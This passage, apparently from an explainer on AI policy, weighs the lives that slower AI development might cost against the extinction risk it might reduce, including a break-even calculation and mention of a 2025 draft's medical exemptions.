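Slower AI development could also lead to avoidable deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The 2025 draft allows exemptions for medical AI, but the exempt systems would not discover everything that a more capable general model might.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes. A year's delay that caused ten million deaths would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today. Someone who puts that chance at 10% might easily expect a year of safety research to achieve this, but someone who thinks the danger is remote, or that researchers would waste the year, would not.
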